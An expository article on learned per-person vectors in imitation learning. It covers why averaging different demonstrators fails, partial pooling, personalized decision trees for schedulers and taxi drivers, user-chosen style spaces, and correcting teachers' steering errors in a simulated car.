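# Learned per-person vectors for human demonstrators, and whose preferences a system learns

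## Why averaging over different people fails, and what a per-person vector adds

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of people, called demonstrators, doing it. Each record pairs a demonstrator's action with the state features, which are facts about the situation such as a car's speed or the distance to the vehicle ahead. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The goal is to find a policy that reproduces the recorded actions. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, a neural network learns to predict the action from the state. Imitation learning is attractive when nobody can write down a good numerical goal. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives driving as an example, since a driver has to balance safety, comfort and efficiency.

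Large datasets usually come from many people, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) finds that behaviour cloning and several of its successors assume a single, near-optimal expert, and that even methods meant for noisy data make a version of this assumption. A pooled model is trained on everyone's records without labels showing who produced which. The alternative is to give each person a per-person vector, a short list of learned numbers that represents them in the model, and to train these vectors together with a shared network. Papers also call such a vector an embedding, a style vector or a user latent. The same choice arises when people rate outputs instead of demonstrating actions, for instance when one reward model averages over raters who disagree about chatbot answers.

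### Ten drivers and a slow car

Suppose ten drivers each come up behind a slow car on a road with room to pass on either side. Six steer left (+1) and four steer right (−1), though the state features are the same for all ten. Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) use this situation in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* to show how a method fails when it assumes that all demonstrators are alike.

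A common way to fit a policy to a continuous action such as steering is to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. For the ten drivers, this means finding the a that minimises 6(a − 1)² + 4(a + 1)². The minimum is at the mean, (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, which is almost straight ahead, into the car. The average squared error is 0.96 at 0.2, compared with 1.6 for always steering left and 2.4 for always steering right, so the collision has a lower training error than either action the drivers took. A larger network would not help, because 0.2 is the exact optimum.

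*Heterogeneous Learning from Demonstration* (Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) describes older work by Sammut and others on pilots who all flew the same flight plan. Averaging the pilots' trajectories gave worse results than using a single trajectory. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) reports the same problem on real roads. The tests measured how often a car swerved towards a side road at three awkward places, with three runs per model and slight swerves counted as half. A regression network swerved 89% of the time, compared with 33% for a network that outputs a weighted mixture of possible steering angles. The paper's energy-based models fell between the two and did not improve overall driving, probably because the route had so few places where more than one steering angle made sense.

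A pooled model can avoid the mean by predicting probabilities. For the ten drivers, it predicts 60% left and 40% right, which describes the group correctly and assigns no probability to the collision. But it describes each individual driver poorly. If each driver always passes on the same side, the model's best single guess, left, is wrong about the same four people every time, and more data on them will not change that.

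A policy that draws its action afresh at every moment can also drive badly, because it may start left and then change to the right. At 60/40 odds, three draws in a row agree only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). The danger is mostly in the first moments, because once the car has visibly moved over, its position is part of the state, and the recorded drivers in that position all carried on. Li and colleagues found a similar fault in a racing simulator, using human drives that passed another car on either side. They trained an imitator on the pooled drives against a second network that scored how human each move looked. The imitator passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. They attribute this to the second network, which scored single moments rather than the whole manoeuvre.

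Even the 60/40 split is not guaranteed. Many recent robot policies are diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise step by step from a random starting point, so different starting points can lead to different actions. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) trained such policies to turn a T-shaped block, with equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise demonstrations in every training batch. Across all ten random seeds, each policy still attempted the same direction nearly every time. The favoured direction varied with the seed, the random number that started the training, so the seed in effect determined which half of the demonstrators the robot resembled.

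Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, trace this kind of collapse to sparse data. A recording normally contains each exact observation once, with one action, and a large network memorises the pair. In an artificial task with four equally good actions and 1,000 samples, a policy trained on one action per observation used only one of the four. A policy trained on 100 actions at each of ten observations used all four equally. With 100,000 samples, the two approaches no longer differed. They propose querying the demonstrator repeatedly from the same state, which recovers the spread of choices in the data but does not identify whose choices they are.

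Averaging does not explain every failure in imitation learning. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression with generative policies on 28 common robot benchmarks, using the same network designs for both, and found that they performed about equally well on most. Generative policies did better on tasks that demand high precision, but not because they could capture several distinct actions. On one block-pushing task, replacing the policy's random draws with their mean lowered the success rate only from 0.97 to 0.95. But these benchmarks accept any action that completes the task. A system that has to predict a particular person, or act as that person would wish, must meet a stricter standard, which the 60/40 model fails to meet for four drivers out of ten.

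If the input also includes the driver's identity, the same network can raise its predicted probability of passing on the left towards 1 for driver 3, who passes on the left, and lower it towards 0 for driver 8, who passes on the right.

### Shared parameters and individual ones

In symbols, the policy is

π(a | s, w_p; θ),

the probability of action a in state s for person p. The weights θ of the shared network are the same for everybody. The vector w_p, perhaps three or ten numbers long, belongs to person p alone. Paleja and colleagues simply join w_p to the state features, so that the network receives one longer input. What all drivers have in common, such as how a car responds to the wheel, can then go into θ, and w_p has to account only for how this person departs from the rest.

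Training looks for the θ and the vectors that together make the recorded actions most probable. With a_pt and s_pt for the action and state of person p at time t, the loss is

L = Σ_p Σ_t −log π(a_pt | s_pt, w_p; θ) + (λ/2) Σ_p ‖w_p‖²,

where the last term keeps the vectors small, for a reason that partial pooling will supply. One step of gradient descent changes both kinds of parameter:

θ ← θ − η_θ ∂L/∂θ

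w_p ← w_p − η_w ∂L/∂w_p

Here η_θ and η_w are step sizes. The step for θ uses everyone's records, while the step for w_p uses only p's own, because w_p appears in no other term of the loss. *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Paleja and Gombolay, 2019) uses the same two updates with a different measure of error, and takes both steps at once because that worked better than alternating in the paper's trials.

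The ten drivers show what the shared parameters learn and what the per-person vectors learn. If we leave out the state, the probability that driver p passes left is σ(b + w_p), where σ is the logistic function, b is the only shared parameter and w_p is a single number. We start from the pooled solution, b = 0.405 and every w_p = 0, which gives every driver a 60% chance of passing left. For one recorded pass, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for a driver who went left and 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for one who went right. Over the group these sum to 6 × (−0.4) + 4 × 0.6 = 0, so b doesn't change. But each w_p is updated only by its own driver's gradient, so after one step of size 1 it is +0.4 for the left-passers and −0.6 for the right-passers. The model now gives the left-passers a 69% chance of going left and the right-passers 45%, so the side it rates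 more likely is correct for all ten drivers.

In a large network, this is less certain to work because training can produce a policy that doesn't use the extra input. Li and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards mutual information between their latent code and the behaviour it produces.

### A table or an encoder

The simpler of the two ways to obtain w_p is a table with one row per person. The program looks up p's row, feeds it to the network and adjusts it by gradient descent. *Integrating Random Effects in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same method for any variable with many categories. The table has one row per category and one column per vector entry, and is trained with the network's ordinary loss. It grows with the population, so a million raters with ten numbers each need ten million parameters, many of them estimated from only a handful of records.

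The other way is an encoder, a second network that takes a person's records as input and returns the vector. Its size does not depend on the number of people, and *MMbeddings* (Simchoni and Rosset, 2025) presents this as its method's main advantage. The encoder in that method returns a mean and a variance for each entry, so it also measures how uncertain the vector is. *Cross-Scenario Controller Parameter Transformation from Real-World Driving Data through Flow Matching* (2026) uses an encoder for drivers. A transformer network turns each recorded approach into a summary, and another component merges a driver's summaries into a profile of ten numbers. Training requires the profile from a single approach to lie in the same space as the profile from the full set, so that one recorded approach is enough to place a driver in that space.

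An encoder can give a newcomer a vector immediately, but it can register only the kinds of difference that mattered among the people it was trained on. A table has no row for a newcomer. The usual solution is adaptation, which freezes θ, creates a new vector, and fits only that vector to the newcomer's first few records. A few records can be enough to fit a few numbers, but not the weights of a whole network. Freezing θ also leaves the predictions for everyone else unchanged. *From Noise to Control* (2026) fits a vector this way to one new demonstration. Paleja and colleagues start the newcomer's vector at the mean of the training vectors and update it after every observed action.

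The personal model's first predictions can be bad. Paleja and Gombolay (2019) found that an ordinary pooled network could do better early in an episode, before the vector had settled. They built a hybrid that uses the pooled network until the vector changes by less than a set amount from one step to the next, then switches to the personal model.

### Between one model for all and one for each

A pooled model trains on all the data but doesn't capture the differences between people. Training a separate model for each person captures those differences but wastes most of the data, because each model has to learn even the behavior everyone shares from a single person's records. Sorting people into k clusters and training one model per cluster gives each model only about 1/k of the data and still treats everyone within a cluster as the same.

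In a 2020 paper, Paleja and Gombolay tried several of these options on replays of the strategy game StarCraft II. Separate networks for three clusters of play had a prediction loss 62% higher than one pooled network's. A shared network with a per-player vector did no better than the pooled one (101.6% of its loss). The vector helped only in a network with a memory for earlier moves, where it lowered the loss from 98.9% to 87.2% of the pooled network's.

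*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared policies on a real robot, using data from human operators who folded T-shirts by remote control. A policy fine-tuned only on the busiest operator's 19.5 hours of data completed 2 of 10 test folds, and it overfitted so early that the team cut its training short. A policy fine-tuned on all operators' data without identifiers completed 4. When the team added each operator's identifier to the instruction during training, the policy completed 8 folds when given the busiest operator's identifier and 6 when given none. Ten trials per condition is very few, and the identifier was text rather than a learned per-person vector. Still, labeling each record with its operator seems to have helped the shared part of the model as well as the personal part.

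Statistics has long had a name for the ground between the extremes: partial pooling. Gelman and Hill, in *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*, treat the extremes as special cases of a single model, with the variance between groups set to zero or to infinity. Their chapter *Multilevel linear models* works through 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses across 85 Minnesota counties. Complete pooling gives every county the overall average. No pooling gives each county its own, and the highest then belongs to Lac Qui Parle County on the strength of two measurements. The compromise is a weighted average,

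estimate for county j ≈ (n_j ȳ_j/σ² + ȳ_all/τ²) / (n_j/σ² + 1/τ²),

where n_j is the number of measurements in the county, ȳ_j their mean, ȳ_all the overall mean, σ² the variance within counties and τ² the variance between them. With the chapter's estimates, σ = 0.76 and τ = 0.33, the group as a whole counts for about five measurements. Lac Qui Parle's own average therefore gets a weight of roughly a quarter. A county with no measurements gets the overall average.

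Quantities like these county levels are random effects, meaning individual departures from a common value that are assumed to come from a shared distribution. Simchoni and Rosset point out that learned vectors are closely related to random effects. In one of their examples, a classic model of orange tree growth, each tree has its own numbers for its final girth, the time to reach half that girth, and the time scale of its growth. In effect, each tree has a three-entry vector inside a shared formula. A neural network replaces the formula with a more flexible function.

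The penalty in the loss above represents the shared distribution. Assuming that each entry of w_p comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ² adds ‖w_p‖²/(2τ²) to the loss, so λ is 1/τ². The data terms grow with every record but the penalty does not, so people with few records stay near the average. A very large λ gives back the pooled model. Setting λ to zero removes the pull toward the average, but nobody gets a fully separate model because θ is still shared.

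Pulling each driver's estimate toward the group average makes it less accurate for drivers who pass on the right than for those who pass on the left. Suppose, as in the radon data, that the group average counts as much as five observations. A newcomer with no record gets an estimate of 0.2. If she then passes once on the right, her estimate becomes (−1 + 5 × 0.2)/6 = 0, which is straight ahead. After five passes on the right it is −0.4, and after twenty it is −0.76. A newcomer who passes on the left has an estimate of 0.6 after five passes and 0.84 after twenty, closer to the truth at every stage only because more of the earlier drivers passed on the left. The correction is slow because of the assumption that people sometimes change sides. If they never did, the variance within a person would be close to zero and one pass would be enough to show which side she prefers.

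Starting a newcomer at the mean vector is therefore a substantive choice, because the system treats her as the average person until it gets data from her, which may never happen. The average person may not resemble anyone. If training has moved six people's vectors to +1 and four to −1, the mean is 0.2, and the shared network has had nobody near that value to learn from.

### Style, skill and values

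The loss does not specify what w_p should contain, so w_p can encode anything that makes p's actions more predictable than the state features alone do. This includes at least three different things. Style is a choice among ways of acting that serve the purpose equally well. Skill is how well a person carries out what they are trying to do. Values are what they are trying to achieve and what they would give up for it.

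Driver 8 may pass on the right out of habit, or because she judges gaps on the left badly and has learned to avoid them. She may also care more than the others about keeping clear of oncoming traffic, and accept a slower pass to do so. Her choice is recorded as −1 in each case, so the gradient and the vector are the same, but the reason matters to what the system should do. It can copy a habit without harm, but if the aim is good driving, copying a weakness is a mistake. If she is acting on a value, outvoting her six to four is a decision about whose preferences count.

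The T-shirt folding experiment shows how easily an operator's skill, style and values can be confused. Allshire and colleagues gave their policy the identifier of a slower operator, whose demonstrations averaged 205 seconds, compared with 59 for the busiest operator, and ended in worse folds. With the slower operator's identifier, the robot completed 5 of 10 shirts, and three of the five folds were rated low in quality. With the busiest operator's identifier, one of eight folds was rated low. The identifier plainly encoded skill as well as style. It may also have encoded something like a standard, because with the busiest operator's identifier the robot often went back to flatten a half-folded shirt again, which fits an operator who was stricter about when a step was finished. It is hard to tell from the folding alone whether to call that skill or values.

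A vector can also encode things that are not properties of the person. *DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) collected 975 hours of everyday driving from 465 drivers in 115 vehicle models. The driving situation, speed range and vehicle explained between 29% and 60% of the variance in simple behavioural statistics. A network trained on the vehicle's motion recognised drivers who were not in its training data with a score of 0.935 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The score fell to 0.811 when the comparison matched vehicle model and driving conditions. The score of a model that used only the forward video fell from 0.937 to 0.675, and further tests suggested that it had been recognising people's usual roads.

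Wang and colleagues also found that feeding their best vector for recognising drivers into a model of future motion made its predictions 0.2% worse. A vector fitted for prediction from five minutes of driving cut the error in predictions five seconds ahead by about 0.8%. They conclude that identity, style and personalised prediction are "related but not interchangeable".

Accurate prediction alone therefore does not show whether a model has learned a person's style, skill or values. Inspecting the numbers in the vector does not show this either, because they have no fixed meaning. If we rotate every vector in the same way and undo the rotation in the network's first layer, the numbers change but the predictions stay the same. To find out whether driver 8 has a habit, a weakness or a concern, we need evidence besides her passes, such as what she does when the left side is plainly clear or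 how she judges other people's passes.

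## Schedulers and taxi drivers: vectors that describe a strategy

The Personalized Neural Tree is a decision tree that takes a per-person vector as part of its input. Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019) describe an early version in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning from Heterogeneous Decision-Making via Personalized Embeddings*. The final version, *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. The demonstrators decide which job a worker should do next, or where a taxi should look for a passenger. They face the same constraints, such as deadlines and travel times, but weigh considerations differently, so the vector has to represent a strategy.

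### Types, codes and vectors

An older way to deal with demonstrators who differ is to sort them into types. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) observed that people working in teams usually follow only a few high-level strategies. They treat each demonstration as a sequence of alternating human and robot actions, and describe each type by a table of probabilities that one action follows another. Their algorithm starts with random tables, assigns each sequence to the table that makes it most probable, and recomputes each table from the sequences assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. They run the algorithm 20 times for each number of types from two to ten, and choose the number using a score that penalises extra parameters. With ten possible actions, each additional type adds 90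 parameters.

The method then infers a reward function for each type from that type's data alone. When a new person arrives, the robot keeps a probability for each type and uses these probabilities to plan. Paleja and Gombolay object that a person may combine several types. The probabilities only partly address this, because they represent uncertainty about which type a person belongs to, and someone halfway between two types remains so however long the robot watches.

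InfoGAIL, the method of Li and colleagues, trains one network on all the data and adds a code with a fixed number of possible values. In their test, which used 80 drives with cars passing on either side, the code had two values. Without labels, the system matched 81.9% of the recorded moments to the correct side. Ordinary clustering matched 55.4%, and a convolutional network, which needs labels, matched 90.8%. But each drive gets its own code value, so someone who passes left one day and right the next would get both values. That is reasonable for describing manoeuvres, but it doesn't tell us how a particular driver behaves.

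*Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (2019) supports discrete codes, arguing that behaviours often differ in obvious, separate ways and that a handful of categories makes a policy easier to control. Discrete codes suit a choice like passing left or right, but they suit scheduling less well, since one dispatcher may care twice as much about deadlines as about distance and another only slightly more. Paleja and colleagues therefore use a continuous vector. They also argue that choosing the wrong vector length does less harm than choosing the wrong number of clusters.

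### A decision tree with gradual tests

An ordinary decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests. A small change in a person's vector usually leaves every test with the same result, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot improve the vector. A differentiable tree replaces each yes or no with a probability. At node i of the Personalized Neural Tree, this is

y_i = σ(α ψ_i · (β_i ∘ x − φ_i)),

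where x contains the state features and the per-person vector. The weights β_i multiply the features one by one (this is what ∘ means), and φ_i holds a threshold for each. The selector ψ_i has a 1 for the feature with the highest learned importance and 0 for all others, so each node tests a single feature. The number α sets how sharply the probability changes around the threshold. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf has a weight for every action, and the tree adds up these weights in proportion to the probability of reaching each leaf.

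In one of the paper's simple test tasks, a state consists of x, which is 0 or 1, and z, which is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Every demonstrator follows one of two rules. Under rule 1, the answer y equals x when z is above 0, and under rule 2, y equals x when z is below 0. Otherwise, y is 0 under both rules. Each demonstrator gives 20 answers, and the state features do not include which rule the demonstrator follows.

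Suppose training has given people who follow rule 1 the vector w = 1 and people who follow rule 2 the vector w = −1. One path through the tree tests whether w > 0, then z > 0, then x > 0.5, and ends at a leaf for y = 1. Another path leads to y = 1 when w and z are both below 0. Take z = 0.4, x = 1 and α = 5. For someone who follows rule 1, the tests on the first path have probabilities 0.993, 0.881 and 0.924, which multiply to 0.81. For someone who follows rule 2, the two paths together give y = 1 a probability of about 0.11. Because these probabilities change smoothly with w, each observed answer can move the vector in the right direction.

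After training, Paleja and colleagues turn the model into an ordinary tree by letting α grow towards infinity, which makes every test a yes or no. Each leaf keeps only its most heavily weighted action. In an early version, this conversion lowered accuracy on the hidden-rule task from 94.79% to 89.15% and left it at 100% on a simpler version of the scheduling task. The team also tried fitting an ordinary tree to vectors that a neural network had already learned, which scored 77.70% and 17.65% on the two tasks, respectively. Learning the tree and the vectors together therefore seems to matter.

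The converted tree is only partly readable. A test such as "z above 0" is easy to understand, but a test on the second number in a person's vector is not. We can see that two people take different branches at that node, but we have to work out why from the actions below it. We also cannot use the converted tree to find a new person's vector, so we have to find it first with the original differentiable tree.

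### Learning from the jobs not chosen

In the scheduling task, two workers have to complete 20 jobs without missing deadlines or being in the same place at once. The demonstrators are programs with three hidden numbers each: a weight for urgent jobs, a weight for nearby jobs, and a switch that favours either high or low job numbers. Each program always picks the job with the highest total.

Each choice also gives information about the jobs the scheduler passed over. Suppose job A is due in 5 minutes and is 8 metres away, while job B is due in 12 minutes and is 2 metres away. A scheduler who puts deadlines first takes A. The model subtracts B's features from A's, which gives (−7, +6), and joins the result to the scheduler's vector and to facts common to all jobs, such as how many workers are free. This training example gets the label 1, and the reverse comparison, (+7, −6), gets the label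 0. One choice among 20 jobs gives 19 such pairs, or 38 examples. A scheduler who prefers nearby jobs would produce the same differences with the opposite labels, and the model can fit both schedulers only by using their vectors.

To predict a choice, the model combines its answers for all the pairs:

P(a) = Σ_a′ f(a, a′) / Σ_a′ Σ_a″ f(a′, a″),

where f(a, a′) is the model's score for this person choosing a over a′. An action is likely if it does well against most of the alternatives.

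Paleja and Gombolay had earlier found that such comparisons made a network with per-person vectors about four times as accurate on a similar scheduling task. So part of the tree's advantage over methods that don't use comparisons may come from the comparisons rather than the vector. The comparisons also assume that everything a person didn't choose was worse. A NeurIPS reviewer of Paleja and colleagues' paper pointed out that a person might have been just as happy with another action, which would make the label misleading.

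### Making the vector recoverable from behaviour

The tree could still ignore the vector and give everybody the same policy, a failure known as posterior collapse. Paleja and colleagues guard against it by adapting InfoGAIL's mutual-information term to a person's vector w and the resulting behaviour τ:

G(w; τ) = H(w) − H(w | τ).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. G is therefore the amount by which watching the behaviour reduces our uncertainty about the vector. Computing it exactly would require the true probability of every vector given the behaviour, which is not available. An extra network q, which we can call the recovery network, supplies an estimate. On average, no estimate can beat the true probabilities, so

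G(w; τ) ≥ E[log q(w | s, a)] + H(w).

Raising the right-hand side raises a guaranteed minimum for G. In training, this works as follows:

1. The tree takes a state and person p's vector w_p, and produces an action.
2. The recovery network takes the state and the action, without w_p, and produces an estimate ŵ of the vector.
3. The loss adds the squared error (w_p − ŵ)² to the error in predicting what the person really did.
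4. Gradient descent improves the recovery network's estimates, and also changes the tree so that its actions reveal more about the vector.

The squared error comes from treating q as a normal distribution with constant variance, since log q is then −(w_p − ŵ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant.

The hidden-rule task shows why a tree that leaves out the vector does badly on this term. Suppose half the vectors are +1 and half are −1. If the tree gives everyone the same answers, the answers contain no information about w, so the best estimate is always the mean, 0, and the squared error is 1. If the tree follows each person's rule, its answer reveals the vector whenever x is 1, and the error is 0. When x is 0, the tree answers 0 for everyone and the error is still 1. Since x is 1 half the time, using the vector cuts the average error from 1 to 0.5.

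The term creates two risks. The tree could reduce the error further by giving the two groups different answers when x is 0, although the real people agree there, and only the loss for wrong predictions discourages this. The squared error is also zero if all the vectors are identical, even though identical vectors can't distinguish people. In the full formula, H(w) rules this out, because identical vectors have no entropy. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the distribution of codes before training. Paleja and colleagues learn their vectors, so their proof that the squared error can replace the full formula holds only if H(w) stays constant. In practice, the need to predict different people's actions probably keeps the vectors different. Paleja and colleagues got good results by training the tree first and adding the recovery network later, when the vectors had presumably already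 diverged.

The recovery network is also a reason to keep the shared parameters fixed when adapting to a newcomer, because it would need retraining if the tree changed.

### How well the trees predicted

If x is 0 half the time and the two rules are equally common, a model that receives only x and z can score at most 75% on average in the hidden-rule task (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5). When x is 0, the answer is always 0, so the model can get every case right. When x is 1, half the demonstrators answer 1 and half answer 0, whatever z is, so the model can be right only half the time on average.

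The baselines that Paleja and colleagues tested scored only 54% to 56%. Always answering 0 would have scored 75% if x were 1 in half the states, so either the baselines failed badly or x was usually 1. If x is 1 in a share q of the states, the best possible score without knowing the rule is 1 − q/2, and a limit of 55% would mean that x was 1 about 90% of the time. That fits the paper's remark that random guessing, or always giving the same answer, scores about 50%. The baselines would then have been close to the limit.

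A model that learns the rule as it goes also has a limit on its accuracy. A new demonstrator's answers give no information about her rule until x is 1 for the first time, so the prediction for that decision is a coin toss. An ideal model would therefore average half a mistake per 20 answers, or 97.5% accuracy. The Personalized Neural Tree scored 97.30% according to the paper's table, almost exactly the limit. The paper's text gives 95.30%, which would mean about one mistake per demonstrator instead of one for every two. Even the lower score is far above what is possible without information about the rule.

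The table compares the full model with trees that had no per-person vector.

| Task | Personalized Neural Tree | Differentiable tree, no vector | Ordinary decision tree, no vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule | 97.30% | 55.28% | 55.76% |
| Scheduling | 96.13% | 52.35% | 32.4% |
| Taxi | 88.22% | 76.70% | 74.9% |

The early version of the paper reports that its method outperformed earlier methods for learning from varied demonstrators by about 54% on the synthetic tasks and 13% on the taxi task.

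The scheduling result is impressive as a test of adaptation. The model learned from 150 schedules and then made predictions for 100 demonstrators it had no data on. Training on only 15 schedules lowered accuracy by just about two points. But the demonstrators differed only in three hidden numbers, and the vector also had three entries. There were no differences in skill, or in habits unrelated to the strategy, for the vector to pick up.

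One reviewer complained that accuracy does not show how the policies in Paleja and colleagues' paper depend on the person. The reviewer wanted examples of the differences, for example that one taxi driver's vector sends the car to X and then Y, and another's reverses the order. The scores without a vector show that the vector matters, but not whether any of its entries corresponds to something a dispatcher would recognise, such as caring about deadlines.

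### What the taxi drivers did

The taxi task is closer to human behaviour, though not as close as the label "real-world data" suggests. A driver can look for a passenger in the city, where someone is always waiting but traffic may delay the driver by up to an hour. The village has no traffic, but the driver may have to wait up to an hour for a passenger and finds out how long only on arrival. Paleja and colleagues collected 98 decision trees from people, each setting out when to drive to the city, drive to the airport or wait. They dropped 28 that did not lead to successful trips and used the other 70 to generate the data.

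The people described a strategy and a computer carried it out, so the data don't include human lapses such as getting impatient after 40 minutes in the village or forgetting one's own rule. Dropping the unsuccessful trees also removed the clearest differences in skill. The task suits the model unusually well, because the model is a tree learning to reproduce other trees. Tree structure alone is not enough, since the ordinary decision tree scored only 74.9%, but a method built on other kinds of network started at a disadvantage.

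The taxi test also used new trips by the same 70 people, with 25 trips each for training and 25 for testing, so it gives little evidence about how well the method works for new drivers. The tree without a vector had an error rate of 23.3%, so much of what the drivers did was predictable without knowing who they were. Adding the driver's vector roughly halved the error rate, to 11.8%.

The comparison with earlier methods is weaker than it looks from the scores. Li and colleagues designed InfoGAIL to improve by acting in a simulator and comparing the results with human drives, but Paleja and colleagues ran a version without the simulator. On the hidden-rule task they gave it two codes for the two rules, so its poor score there can't be due to having too few. They also simplified the method of Nikolaidis and colleagues, using standard clustering to group the data and training a network on each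 group, without the reward functions or the planning. The results favour the Personalized Neural Tree when there is only a fixed set of records, but they don't settle which approach is better when a simulator is available, as one evidently was for the taxis.

The paper's supplement has one dataset of people's own movements. Ten people guided a robot arm by hand through four kinds of table-tennis stroke, giving 40 demonstrations. The model predicted which of six categories of movement came next with 59.60% accuracy, compared with 36.70% for the offline InfoGAIL and 18.14% for a pooled network, which is hardly better than chance. This is encouraging, but the vectors may have encoded some of the differences between strokes as well as those between people.

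### Whether people can use the tree

Paleja and colleagues also asked 20 people to work out predictions by hand, once from a converted tree and once from a neural network. The participants rated the tree as more interpretable, and were faster and more accurate with it; the paper reports these differences as significant (p < 0.05). A longer account in the supplement describes 35 responses from university students, but lists groups of 14, 11 and 15, which add up to 40. In that account, participants were not significantly faster with the tree than with one of the two kinds of network tested (p = 0.37).

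A reviewer of Paleja and colleagues found the main result unsurprising, because a tree requires far fewer calculations than a network and nobody would normally run either by hand. The reviewer suggested giving people a faulty model and measuring whether they could find and repair the fault. For a personalised model, a study could also test whether a dispatcher recognises her own strategy in the tree, or can correct the tree if it is wrong. Paleja and colleagues did not test this.

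### Letting people choose their own vector

Paleja and Gombolay inferred vectors for StarCraft II players from their moves, then gave these vectors to a different network that estimated how well a player's game would turn out. That network did worse than one without the vectors. The vectors had meaning only in the network they were trained with.

*PECAN* (2024), by Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey of Virginia Tech, learns a space of styles in which each position is meant to have the same meaning across several tasks. Users then pick a position themselves. The system learns from demonstrations of tasks such as following another car on a highway and crossing an intersection. One encoder identifies the task, and another places the demonstration in the style space, which is a line or a square with values from −1 to 1. A decoder reconstructs the demonstration from the task and the style position.

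People label only demonstrations with extreme styles, such as driving very fast and very close to other cars. Training pulls demonstrations with the same label to the same position, even from different tasks, and pushes different labels into different corners. Milder styles mostly end up in between. In simulations, a version without labels gave the same position different meanings in different tasks. Labelling intermediate styles instead of extremes fixed this in the driving simulation, but the styles no longer changed steadily from one end to the other.

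Nemlekar and colleagues first tested the idea with 14 people who set how far a robot arm should stay from them. Eleven preferred this method to an earlier one whose slider changed meaning from task to task. Two further studies used a simulated car and compared choosing a style directly with a system that repeatedly showed two drives, asked which was better and inferred the style from the answers. Without practice, ten participants needed an average of 6.1 clicks when choosing directly and 7.2 questions when using the other system, but the difference was not statistically significant. After ten minutes of practice with each method, another ten people needed 2.1 clicks or 3.9 questions per style, and nine of them preferred to choose directly.

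Some participants disliked the unlabelled axes. The system cannot easily label them, because it learns which demonstrations are similar without learning what makes them similar. One user of the question-based system complained that it kept offering to raise or lower speed and distance together, when the user wanted to raise one and lower the other.

In the car studies, though, the researchers gave each participant randomly selected speeds and following distances to match, rather than letting them choose how they would like to be driven. The results show that people can find a given style quickly, but not which style they would choose for themselves or whether they would still like it after a week.

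Choosing a style directly avoids a problem with inferring a vector from behaviour. A passenger who drives too fast may want a cautious car, and a vector fitted to her driving would give her a fast one. With Nemlekar and colleagues' system, she can click on a cautious style without providing any driving data. But her options still depend on the demonstrators who supplied the styles and on whoever labelled the extremes, which decided where the corners are. If no demonstrator drove as cautiously as she would like, the square may not include the style she wants.

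## People correcting a simulated car: vectors that describe how a teacher errs

A per-person vector can also describe how someone's actions go wrong. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) asked people to teach a simulated car by correcting its steering. Their method gives each teacher a vector describing habits such as turning the wheel too far or too late, and uses it to fix the teacher's corrections before the car learns from them.

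### Why the learner drives

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the states that people reached by driving well. When the policy makes a small mistake, the car enters a state that the recordings don't cover, where another mistake is more likely. Suppose a policy errs once in every 1,000 decisions on familiar road and never recovers. The car will spend an average of about 5 decisions off course in a drive of 100 decisions, and about 19 in a drive of 200, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the number of decisions spent off course. If the car recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

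DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects data in the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. In the version that Schrum and colleagues used, the person first drives the car once, and the car learns a policy from that drive. Then the car drives itself while the person turns a steering wheel to show what it should be doing. The program adds these corrections to the earlier data, retrains the policy and has the car drive again. If the corrections are good, mistakes stop compounding because the data now include what to do when the car is off course.

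Good corrections are hard to give because the wheel has no effect while the car drives itself. The teacher can't turn it, watch the car respond and ease off, as a driver would. Schrum (2023), in *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction*, gives four teachers as examples. One turned the wheel 34 degrees too far on average and 0.86 seconds late, and another 32 degrees too little and 1.7 seconds late. A third turned it 127 degrees too far and one second early, while the fourth was close to right. Schrum also cites an experiment by Laskey and colleagues in which DAgger did no better than plain imitation when the teachers were ordinary people.

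### Calibration against known answers

The researchers recorded sixteen calibration drives in advance, only some of which reached the goal, a large orange ball. Every participant corrected the same sixteen drives, the first four for practice, believing that a learning program was steering. To measure each participant's errors, the researchers computed the right steering for each moment of the drives. A path planner found a route to the ball that avoided the obstacles, and a controller calculated the wheel angle that would best follow it.

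Call the teacher's wheel angle a and the right angle o. The model predicts the difference d = o − a as follows:

1. An encoder reads the teacher's corrections from shortly before the moment in question to shortly after it, and summarises them. It needs the later ones because a slow teacher's response to a bend shows up only after the bend has begun.
2. A second network takes this summary and the teacher's vector, and outputs an estimate of d.
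3. The program adds the estimate to a, and the car learns from the result.

Training reduces the squared error in d and includes a mutual-information term like the one in the Personalized Neural Tree. For a new teacher, the program fits only her vector, using her calibration drives. It can then repair her corrections on a new course for which nobody has computed the right answers.

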